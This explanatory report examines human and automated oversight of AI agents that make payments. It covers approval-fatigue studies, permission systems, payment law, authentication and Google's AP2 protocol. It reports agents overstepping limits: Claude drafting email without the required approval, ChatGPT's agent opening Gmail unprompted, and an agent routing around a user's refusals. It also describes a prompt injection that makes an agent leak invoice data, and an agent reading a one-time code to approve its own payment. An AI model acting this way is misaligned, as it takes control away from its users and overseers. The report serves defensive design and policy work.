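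Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this account belongs to the supplier" and "this account does not belong to the supplier". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the dataset. In many of the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the test cannot distinguish from correct answers.

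### When the agent writes the summary

A human approver may lack independent information if they rely on the assistant's approval request. Suppose the assistant sends the manager this summary: "£4,800 to our regular supplier for this month's order. The amount matches the purchase order." Both sentences are true, but the summary leaves out the new bank account. The assistant may not have meant to mislead anyone. If it didn't see why the account mattered when it drafted the payment, it will probably leave it out when it describes the payment.

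In the earlier payment design, the approval screen takes its figures directly from the payment order, so the assistant can't misreport them. But the manager can't tell from the screen whether the figures are right, because it shows nothing to compare them with, and a fraudster's account number looks as plausible as a genuine one.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what the dose should be and asks for confirmation. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the original order. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, point out that hospital practice ranges between the two, so a record of a completed double-check does not show that the second nurse checked independently.

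*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how staff on children's wards came to use primed checks to get the two required signatures. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". A manager who has approved the same supplier's invoice every month could easily reason the same way, and nothing in the summary would give them a reason to stop.

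It remains uncertain whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Children's hospitals have relied on it for decades, yet *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), an observational study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses, describes the evidence that it works as scarce. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, of which three were of good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and the other measured only how often nurses did the check. Of all 13 studies, only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the disappointing results may reflect primed checks more than independent ones.

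The remedy for the invoice is to go to the source. The manager could check the new account in four steps:

1. Open the invoice and the supplier record directly, without using the assistant's summary.
2. Take the supplier's phone number from a record that existed before the invoice arrived.
3. Ask the supplier to read out its account number.
4. Compare that number with the one in the payment order.

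The third step matters because a busy person at the supplier may simply agree if the manager reads out the account number and asks "is that right?" The second step matters because calling a phone number printed on a fraudulent invoice will reach the fraudster, as will replying to the email if the fraudster controls the supplier's mailbox. For the same reason, the manager should not ask the assistant to find the phone number, and the assistant should not be able to edit the contact records.

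The call confirms only the account. The manager needs the purchase order to check the amount, and someone has to ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived.

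## Do people catch wrong actions when asked to approve them?

The call to the supplier protects the company only if the manager makes it. An assistant that asks about every action may send the manager dozens of requests a day, almost all of them harmless, and the one with the new bank account will look much like the rest. In experiments published in 2026, people stopped some wrong actions when asked to approve them but let a great many through.

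### A day with seven unrequested actions

Yan, who tested whether a model can label tools by what they do, also studied the people who approve their use. In August 2026, 113 US adults from outside the software industry each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, served the day's stated tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks.

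Every request described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and none concealed a fraud. The study therefore measures whether people refuse actions they did not ask for, which should be easier than noticing a false account number.

Some participants had to allow or deny every action. For others, a language model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The rest set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

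| Design | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent, including rule-setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with referral to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules set by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

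Even the best of the three let through about four in ten of the actions nobody had requested. In the automated-review group, the model had flagged every one of these actions, so those that ran did so because a person approved them. Software that refused whatever the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped the airport ride and two deletions that the tasks required.

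### What people said yes to

The approval rates differ widely between actions. In the last column of this table, the percentages cover only people whose own rule was "ask".

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
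| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which cost nothing and might have been useful. The public post, which would tell strangers that the user was away from home, had the lowest approval rate under every design, so people were evidently considering what they approved. Still, about a fifth of those who reviewed every action let the assistant publish the post, which they had not asked for, and about a third let it permanently delete a work record.

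It is unclear whether these approvals were mistakes, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. Someone who approved the $12 insurance may have decided to buy it. The airport call is the clearest example of an action users may have welcomed, but excluding it does not change the ranking. Approval rates for the other six actions were 32% when users were asked to approve every action, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules.

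### Why standing rules did worse

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant made a request. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Only 26 rules settled the decision beforehand, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". Settling it beforehand ought to help, because people can then decide calmly.

There were 245 overreach actions across the 35 participants. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133. So 148 overreach actions ran under this design, and a person had approved 133 of them at the time.

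The study does not show why people approved more under standing rules. The approval rates exclude people who chose "never", which raises the rates but explains only part of the difference. When automatic outcomes are also counted, 60% of overreach actions ran under standing rules, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve every action. People who had set rules may have felt that any request reaching them had already passed a check, but Yan did not test this.

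Participants also sometimes approved actions they had earlier opposed. Before the day began, they answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, a person had said the assistant should never do something, set the rule to "ask", and then received a request to do it. They approved 24 of these requests. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company could not detect the weaker protection by asking staff how confident they felt.

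All of this took place in a simulation of about 11 minutes, with no real money or private data. People might be more careful with their own bank account, or less careful after months of routine requests. Seven of the 18 actions were wrong, a far higher rate than most assistants would produce.

After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, to bring it closer in size to the others. In the original random sample, that group had only 16 people, but the gap between it and the group asked to approve every action was already 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create the result.

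### What users of coding agents do

Field evidence comes mostly from programmers, because coding agents have asked for permission at scale for longer than office assistants have. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. It describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97% by August.

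An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they do think about some requests. However, people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so these rejections don't show that they would notice a dangerous command.

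Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers in a purpose-built coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). An automated check refused the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

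The automated check refused all but six of the 143 commands that the testers refused, and another 800 that they approved. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught but only 5% of those it missed, where the company would most need a second authoriser.

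Anthropic published these results to support making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no stake in the code and probably had no information about it that the automated check lacked. A finance manager can phone the supplier and get information that no automated check in the office has, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a manager who makes that call would catch a wrong payment.

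In another test, Anthropic found that the check also did less well, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Turning the requests off

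Many people avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session.

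Those users were still supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same research that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it is a poor way to supervise payments because the bank may already have sent the money.

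*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. One prompt was for permission to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

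Programmers report much the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a deadline three hours away.

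Most of the respondents (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but these self-reports may not be reliable. Nearly half of this group said they read carefully, while Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The comparison is loose because they were different people doing different tasks.

Refusing a request does not always stop the agent either. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The programmer could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. If the manager refuses the £4,800 payment, the assistant should not be allowed to propose two payments of £2,400 to the same account.

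These habits predate AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites 2012 research in which few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and a 2010 experiment in which people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias, a separate term from psychology, as a tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and examine it too little. Fatigue would make the manager skip the new account number, whereas automation bias would make the manager see it and assume the assistant had checked it.

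### When the software does not ask

A person can refuse an action only if the software shows it to them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user constantly or to let a language model decide, with little explanation of how it decides.

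The researchers set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude used it to create an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not make Claude ask before every use of the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

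Michael and Roesner conclude that these products can create the appearance of control while reducing actual control. They could not see inside the products, and the products change quickly, so particular settings may have changed since. Only six of the 21 academic proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, so a manager who regretted choosing "always allow" might be unable to undo it.

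### Asking less often

Sending fewer requests could reduce the effect of fatigue without making people good at catching wrong actions. Anthropic's testers did worse as prompts accumulated, but even near the start they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Yan's standing rules reduced requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person and protection was worse, although that design changed more than the number of requests.

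Software can also choose better moments to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that compares the time a check takes with the time a user would lose redoing work after an undetected error. It places a few checks within a long task, instead of one after every step or a single one at the end. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study measured speed and preference, so it doesn't show whether people would stop more harmful actions.

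Approving a whole plan is another way to reduce interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with a single decision about an abstract plan. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people do think about whole plans when asked to approve them. But "pay this week's approved invoices" can look sensible even if one invoice carries a fraudster's account number, so the payment itself would still need a check.

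Reusable approvals with narrow limits, such as letting the agent send email only to addresses at one company, fall somewhere in between. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested such a system with 16 people, 13 of whom said they normally clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. This shows that people will use narrower options when offered them, but not that they choose good limits.

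Yan suggests that software could propose such limits when it detects that a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. The warning seems right for payments. Clicking through twelve invoices from one supplier doesn't mean a manager has decided that the thirteenth needs no review. Yan would at least have the user confirm the new rule, though this adds another prompt.

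### Showing what the action will do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether clearer information helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

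Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four screens. The simplest briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but arranged them around a plain statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

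| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instruction and plain consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The further gain from the plain statement is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People also took about twice as long with the better screens as with the simplest one, and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

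Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which would have kept them alert. A manager who sees one fraudulent invoice a year might stop reading the consequence statement too. The statement also did not help when the harm depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the plain statement.

Hossain and colleagues take the statement from software that records what the tools did, which avoids the problem of agent-written summaries. But the software must first detect the consequence, and in a separate test on 120 harmful cases, it missed seven and its result was inconclusive for another six. For the £4,800 invoice, a useful statement would be that the money will go to an account that differs from the one on file and first appeared in an email this week.

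Based on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues also recommend that the prompt show whether and how the user can undo the action, but they did not test this.

### Interruptions and delays

Warnings work better when they interrupt people. Li and colleagues gave 303 people ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 2.7% noticed a problem when the screen showed a fixed disclaimer, compared with 17.2% when an alert interrupted them. The alert helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. Half of them noticed a problem in a search task, but only 15% did in an email task, which is closer to the manager's situation. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the alerts, apparently because they took them as a sign that the system was well protected.

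There is much less evidence for a delay before confirmation. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user could cancel a reversible action, but did not test one. The action would go ahead if the user did nothing, so this kind of countdown would suit moving an email better than sending £4,800.

A company could instead make the manager wait before the "approve" button works. The closest test of this idea used manipulative chatbot conversations, not approvals. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compared several kinds of warning, including some that made users stop and think before continuing. None led people to flag significantly more manipulation than the control did. The paper suggests that timely, low-effort help may matter more than extra deliberation.

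That result may not carry over to payments, but a manager who waits thirty seconds in front of the same screen learns nothing new about the account. The company could use the time better by having the manager type in the account number that the supplier read out over the phone, so that the payment program can compare it with the one in the order. None of these experiments tested such a step.

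## How does separate authorisation work for payments?

Payment law separated reading a bank account from paying from it years before AI agents could do either. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in January 2018, lets outside firms connect to a customer's account, known as open banking, but treats the two activities as different services. The UK kept its version after leaving the EU.

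| | Account information service | Payment initiation service |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Collects information from the customer's accounts | Sends the customer's bank a payment order at the customer's request |
| Main limits | May use only the accounts the customer chose, and only for the service requested | May not hold the customer's money or change the amount or payee |
| Entry requirements | Registration and insurance | Authorisation, insurance and at least €50,000 of capital |

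HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) proposes to keep the two as separate regulated activities in the UK, though it may redefine them.

An office assistant connected only through an account information service could check whether the company had paid last month's invoice but could not pay this month's. With payment initiation, the assistant could prepare the £4,800 order, but the bank would normally ask the manager to approve it in the bank's own app before sending the money.

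The law separates the services but lets one firm hold both permissions, so it does not guarantee that separate parties provide them. The separation also has no effect if the assistant works through the manager's own online banking session.

### Tying an approval to one amount and one payee

UK and EU rules require payment providers to apply strong customer authentication when a customer initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The two must be independent, so that a thief who gets one does not automatically get the other.

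For online payments PSD2 adds dynamic linking, which ties the approval to the payment itself. For the invoice it works like this:

1. The bank shows the manager the amount, £4,800, and the payee.
2. The manager authenticates, which generates a code specific to that amount and payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the payment the manager agreed to.
4. If anyone changes the amount or the payee, the code stops working.

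The payment program described earlier used a fingerprint of the proposal for much the same purpose. Here the bank enforces the link, so even an assistant that had taken over the company's own software could not redirect the money after the manager approved the payment.

When the manager approves a batch, the code has to match only the total and the list of payees, not each payee's share. If a faulty assistant swapped the amounts of two invoices, the code would still match.

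Banks may also skip strong authentication for some payments, including small ones, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, payments to payees on the customer's trusted list, and payments through some dedicated corporate systems. Adding a payee to the trusted list needs strong authentication, but a manager who has added a fraudster's account might not be asked to authenticate the next invoice payment.

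Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* points out that an agent has no fingerprint. An agent may still be able to approve a payment without one. If the manager's text messages appear on the computer the assistant uses, and the assistant knows the banking password, it can read the one-time code and approve its own payment. The bank would record this as a correct approval by the manager.

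### The successor EU rules

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, adopted its position on both on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Neither text is law yet, because Parliament still has to give them a second reading. Major changes look unlikely, since the chair of Parliament's economic committee had written to the Council in May about an early agreement at that stage (Council of the EU, 2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to PwC Legal, so late 2028 at the earliest.

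The new text matters for agents because of an exception for merchant-initiated transactions, in which the merchant starts the payment and the customer does not authenticate every time. A gym's monthly charge to a member's stored card is one example. A developer might hope to treat an agent's purchases the same way, since the user is not there when the agent pays.

Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that under the Council's text, a purchase a customer asks an agent to make is not merchant-initiated, because the customer triggered the payment. The text also requires the customer to give the mandate to the merchant, whereas an agent's user gives it to the agent. The customer can still give the merchant a standing mandate, with strong authentication if it is set up remotely and the payment provider is involved. On this reading, the company could let its stationery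 supplier charge it every month, but it could not give the assistant a general mandate and call every later purchase merchant-initiated. Berryman is one practitioner interpreting a text that no court has considered, though the argument follows the wording closely.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Dynamic linking ties an approval to a payment but not to what the customer is buying. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to link the goods, the payment and the user's permission. Google launched it in 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version focused on card payments with the user present. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases made after the user has left. FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards,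 is now standardising AP2.

AP2 uses two mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a payment mandate proves to the payment side that the agent may pay for it. UCP, the commerce protocol AP2 fits into, describes the first as protecting the business and the second as protecting funds. Both mandates contain a hash of the same checkout, so attaching the payment to a different basket would create a visible mismatch.

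| Party | What it signs or checks |
|---|---|
| Merchant | Signs the checkout, then checks that the checkout mandate matches it |
| Trusted surface, a screen with no language model behind it | Shows the user the terms and obtains the user's signature |
| Shopping agent | Assembles both mandates, and signs the final ones only when the user is absent |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment credential |
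| Merchant's payment processor | Checks that the credential is for this checkout |

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. It therefore requires ordinary code, and never a language model, to do all the checking.

#### With the user present

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to buy six office chairs. The assistant fills a basket and the merchant returns a signed checkout for £600. The trusted surface shows the manager the chairs and the price, and the manager approves both mandates. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a credential. The merchant then compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and its processor takes the payment. Signed receipts go back to the agent, and the payment receipt also goes to the credential provider.

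If a hijacked assistant swapped the chairs for a laptop after the manager approved the purchase, the hashes would no longer match and the merchant would have to refuse it. The manager approved these chairs at this price, so a human decided on the transaction. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose.

#### With the user absent

When the manager will not be present for the purchase, the trusted surface asks them beforehand to approve open mandates, which set limits instead of naming a specific basket. For example, the manager might let the assistant buy up to six chairs from either of two shops by Friday, for no more than £600. The open mandates include the assistant's public key so that no other program can use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry date that gives the assistant time to finish.

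The assistant later finds a basket and signs closed mandates with its own key. It presents these with the open ones, and software at the merchant and the credential provider checks the purchase against the manager's limits. The manager approved those limits, but no person reviews the chairs the assistant chose. If the manager forgot to specify adjustable chairs, six fixed ones would pass.

Dynamic linking is also a problem for the open mandate, because it requires one payee and one amount, while the mandate can cover two shops and any price up to £600. In the EU, the final purchase therefore seems to need either a fresh authentication by the manager or an exemption.

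#### Where the checks may not be independent

AP2 allows one organisation to play several or all of its five roles. A platform that ran the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet would be checking its own work, even though every signature would be valid. The merchant can also rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of verifying a signature from the user's own credential. It then trusts the agent company's claim that the user agreed.

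Another weakness is that an agent could try to reuse its permission, for example by spending a £600 allowance in full at each of two shops. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol is otherwise designed not to trust the agent. A careful credential provider would therefore keep its own record of which mandates the agent had used.

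### Cards, wallets and budgets

Visa and Mastercard announced their own agent schemes in 2025. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can restrict to a particular agent and cancel without cancelling the card. The user can set limits, such as a maximum amount. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects people to hand over authority gradually as they gain confidence through use, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).

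A card's issuer can use a token to identify which agent is paying, but not what the user asked the agent to buy. Merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standards, is developing a framework that would give them access to it.

The word "wallet" covers two different arrangements. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires a person to approve every purchase. A pre-funded wallet holds only the money the user puts in, which the agent can spend without approval.

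| Arrangement | What approves the transaction when the agent pays |
|---|---|
| Bank transfer with dynamic linking | A human, for one amount and one payee |
| AP2 with the user present | A human, for one basket |
| ChatGPT Wallet | A human, for each purchase |
| AP2 with the user absent | A rule, made of limits the user approved earlier |
| Card token with limits | A rule, unless the issuer asks the cardholder to authenticate |
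| Standing mandate to a merchant | A rule, set by the terms the customer agreed with the merchant |
| Pre-funded wallet with only a cap | A budget |

A budget limits the loss but doesn't check any purchase. A wallet holding £100 can lose at most £100, but if the company refills it every month, a fraudster could steal £1,200 in a year in small amounts. The wallet could pay the £4,800 invoice only if it held at least £4,800, and then the budget would not stop any of the fraud.

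*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) argues that people will not and should not keep approving every purchase, because an agent that needs this approval is merely "a faster checkout button". This is persuasive for routine shopping, especially as people approve so many of the requests they see. But an agent that needs approval would still be useful to a company paying a large invoice to a new account, because it saves the typing and the manager has a reason to slow down before approving.

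### The invoice with every signature in place

Suppose the manager does not notice the changed account number. The assistant prepares the bank transfer, the bank shows the manager £4,800 and the payee, and the manager authenticates with a phone and a fingerprint. Dynamic linking guarantees that the money goes to the account the manager approved, so it does not stop the payment to the fraudster.

Under PSD2, a bank that pays the account number in the order has executed the payment correctly, even if the customer meant to pay someone else. The bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money, which may already be gone.

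AP2's merchant signature would help if the supplier always signed its bills with a key the company already held, because a fraudster who had broken into only the supplier's email could not sign a false bill with that key. But the fraudster could sign with a new key and claim that the supplier had changed its billing system. The company would then have to find out who owned the key instead of who owned the account. AP2 is also built around shop checkouts, and few suppliers who email invoices are likely to use it.

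#### Checking the name on the account

A payee-name check compares the name the payer enters with the name on the account. The UK version, Confirmation of Payee, returns a match, a close match or no match. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a similar check on euro transfers since October 2025. According to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), the successor EU rules will extend the check to all credit transfers, free of charge, 27 months after they enter into force.

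If the fraudster is using a stranger's personal account, the check should return no match. But the check works only if the payment program takes the name from the supplier record rather than the invoice. Suppose the invoice says that the supplier's payments now go through "Northgate Billing Ltd", and the fraudster controls an account in that name. An assistant that copies both the name and the number from the invoice will get a match. A check using the name in the supplier record would fail.

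A fraudster can also register a company whose name closely resembles the supplier's. An honest supplier that trades under one name and banks under another will trigger a false warning. A mismatch normally produces only a warning, which the payer can ignore, so the company has to decide beforehand how its software should handle a close match. Holding the payment is safer than letting the assistant explain the difference away. EU rules also let businesses opt out of the check for payments they submit in bulk, which would be a poor choice for a company whose assistant prepares the batch.

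The name check is quick and adds independent information because it uses the receiving bank's records. It cannot replace calling the supplier on a number the company already had, because only the supplier knows whether it changed banks.

The bank may add its own delay. According to HM Treasury, UK law now allows payment firms to hold certain payments for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a scam and need time to contact the customer. This helps only if the bank reaches a person, because an AI assistant that manages the customer's inbox could reply to the bank and confirm the payment.

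### How regulators treated agent payments in 2026

British regulators moved over the year from applying existing rules towards writing new ones. In March the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) promised to consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed" (Payment Expert, 2026). In April its chief data officer went further, saying in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* that agentic commerce demands "a fundamentally new approach" (Rusu, 2026). In June its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that accountability had to remain clear and that firms should design agents with the right human oversight (Rathi, 2026).

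In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said it was unrealistic to expect a person to check everything that agents do. She listed consent for multiple transactions and liability for mistaken or fraudulent ones among the biggest issues.

The two positions are compatible if oversight can mean setting the limits and answering for the results instead of approving each payment. Payments would then normally use something like AP2's open mandates, and oversight would depend much more on how good the limits are. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules blocked less overreach than those who approved every action.

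HM Treasury's consultation, which ran from 14 July to 6 October according to Buckingham Capital Consulting, accepts that the UK regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change. Separately, the government has committed to revoking the detailed regulations on strong authentication so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes. The Treasury cites a review which found that those standards had reduced fraud but also created burdensome friction. Revoking them could make it easier to accommodate agents, but it could also weaken a protection that works against hijacked agents, unless the FCA keeps some equivalent of dynamic linking.

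In a review for the FCA, Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, set out what agents in finance would need. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, one requirement is that firms know who authorised an agent and what authority it has. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA announced plans in October for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

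The main development in the EU was the general rewrite of payment law. The Council of the EU (2026) lists adapting the rules to new technology among its aims. But if Berryman is right, a definition meant for subscriptions and similar charges will settle one of the most practical questions about agents.

### Who bears the loss

Under existing law, a customer's right to a refund depends first on whether they authorised the payment. Under PSD2, the provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer may have to bear up to €50 (£35 in the UK) of the loss if their card or login details were stolen, and all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the customer authorised the payment, the provider generally owes no refund. Larger businesses can agree to weaker protection in their contracts.

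It is harder to tell whether a payment was authorised when an agent makes it. Pinsent Masons give the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month. The user has approved the budget but none of the purchases, so it is unclear which purchases would count as unauthorised. They suggest that regulators could ask whether the user authorised the agent to act at all, and whether the particular payment stayed within the limits.

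Current rules probably apply as follows to four ways a payment can go wrong. No court appears to have settled the second and third.

| What happens | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's token and spends with it | Unauthorised, so the provider normally refunds |
| The agent exceeds a limit the user set | Arguably unauthorised, especially if the provider knew the limit |
| The agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing | Probably authorised, with no clear rule moving the loss to anyone else |
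| A fraudster deceives the manager into approving | Authorised, though UK scam reimbursement may apply |

In Wagman's example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an airline's counteroffer that removes the checked bags. Every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the airline, the platform or the payment provider. Wagman finds no rule for deciding who bears it.

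Even a clear instruction may be hard to prove to the party that needs to see it. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of a charge, and only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

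AP2 would help here if the shop required a checkout mandate, since the user never approved one. But a shop that accepts an ordinary login token would still sell the shirt. AP2 also doesn't specify how to handle disputes. It supplies evidence of what the user and the merchants saw, but someone else has to decide who pays. A US Senate bill introduced in July, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents to keep records of their actions and NIST to identify or develop standards for proving delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence through every company involved.

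A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should pay for the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. This seems the better test, because that party varies with the type of failure. The assistant's developer is best placed to stop it from buying a shirt against instructions, whereas the company can check a supplier's new bank account with one phone call.

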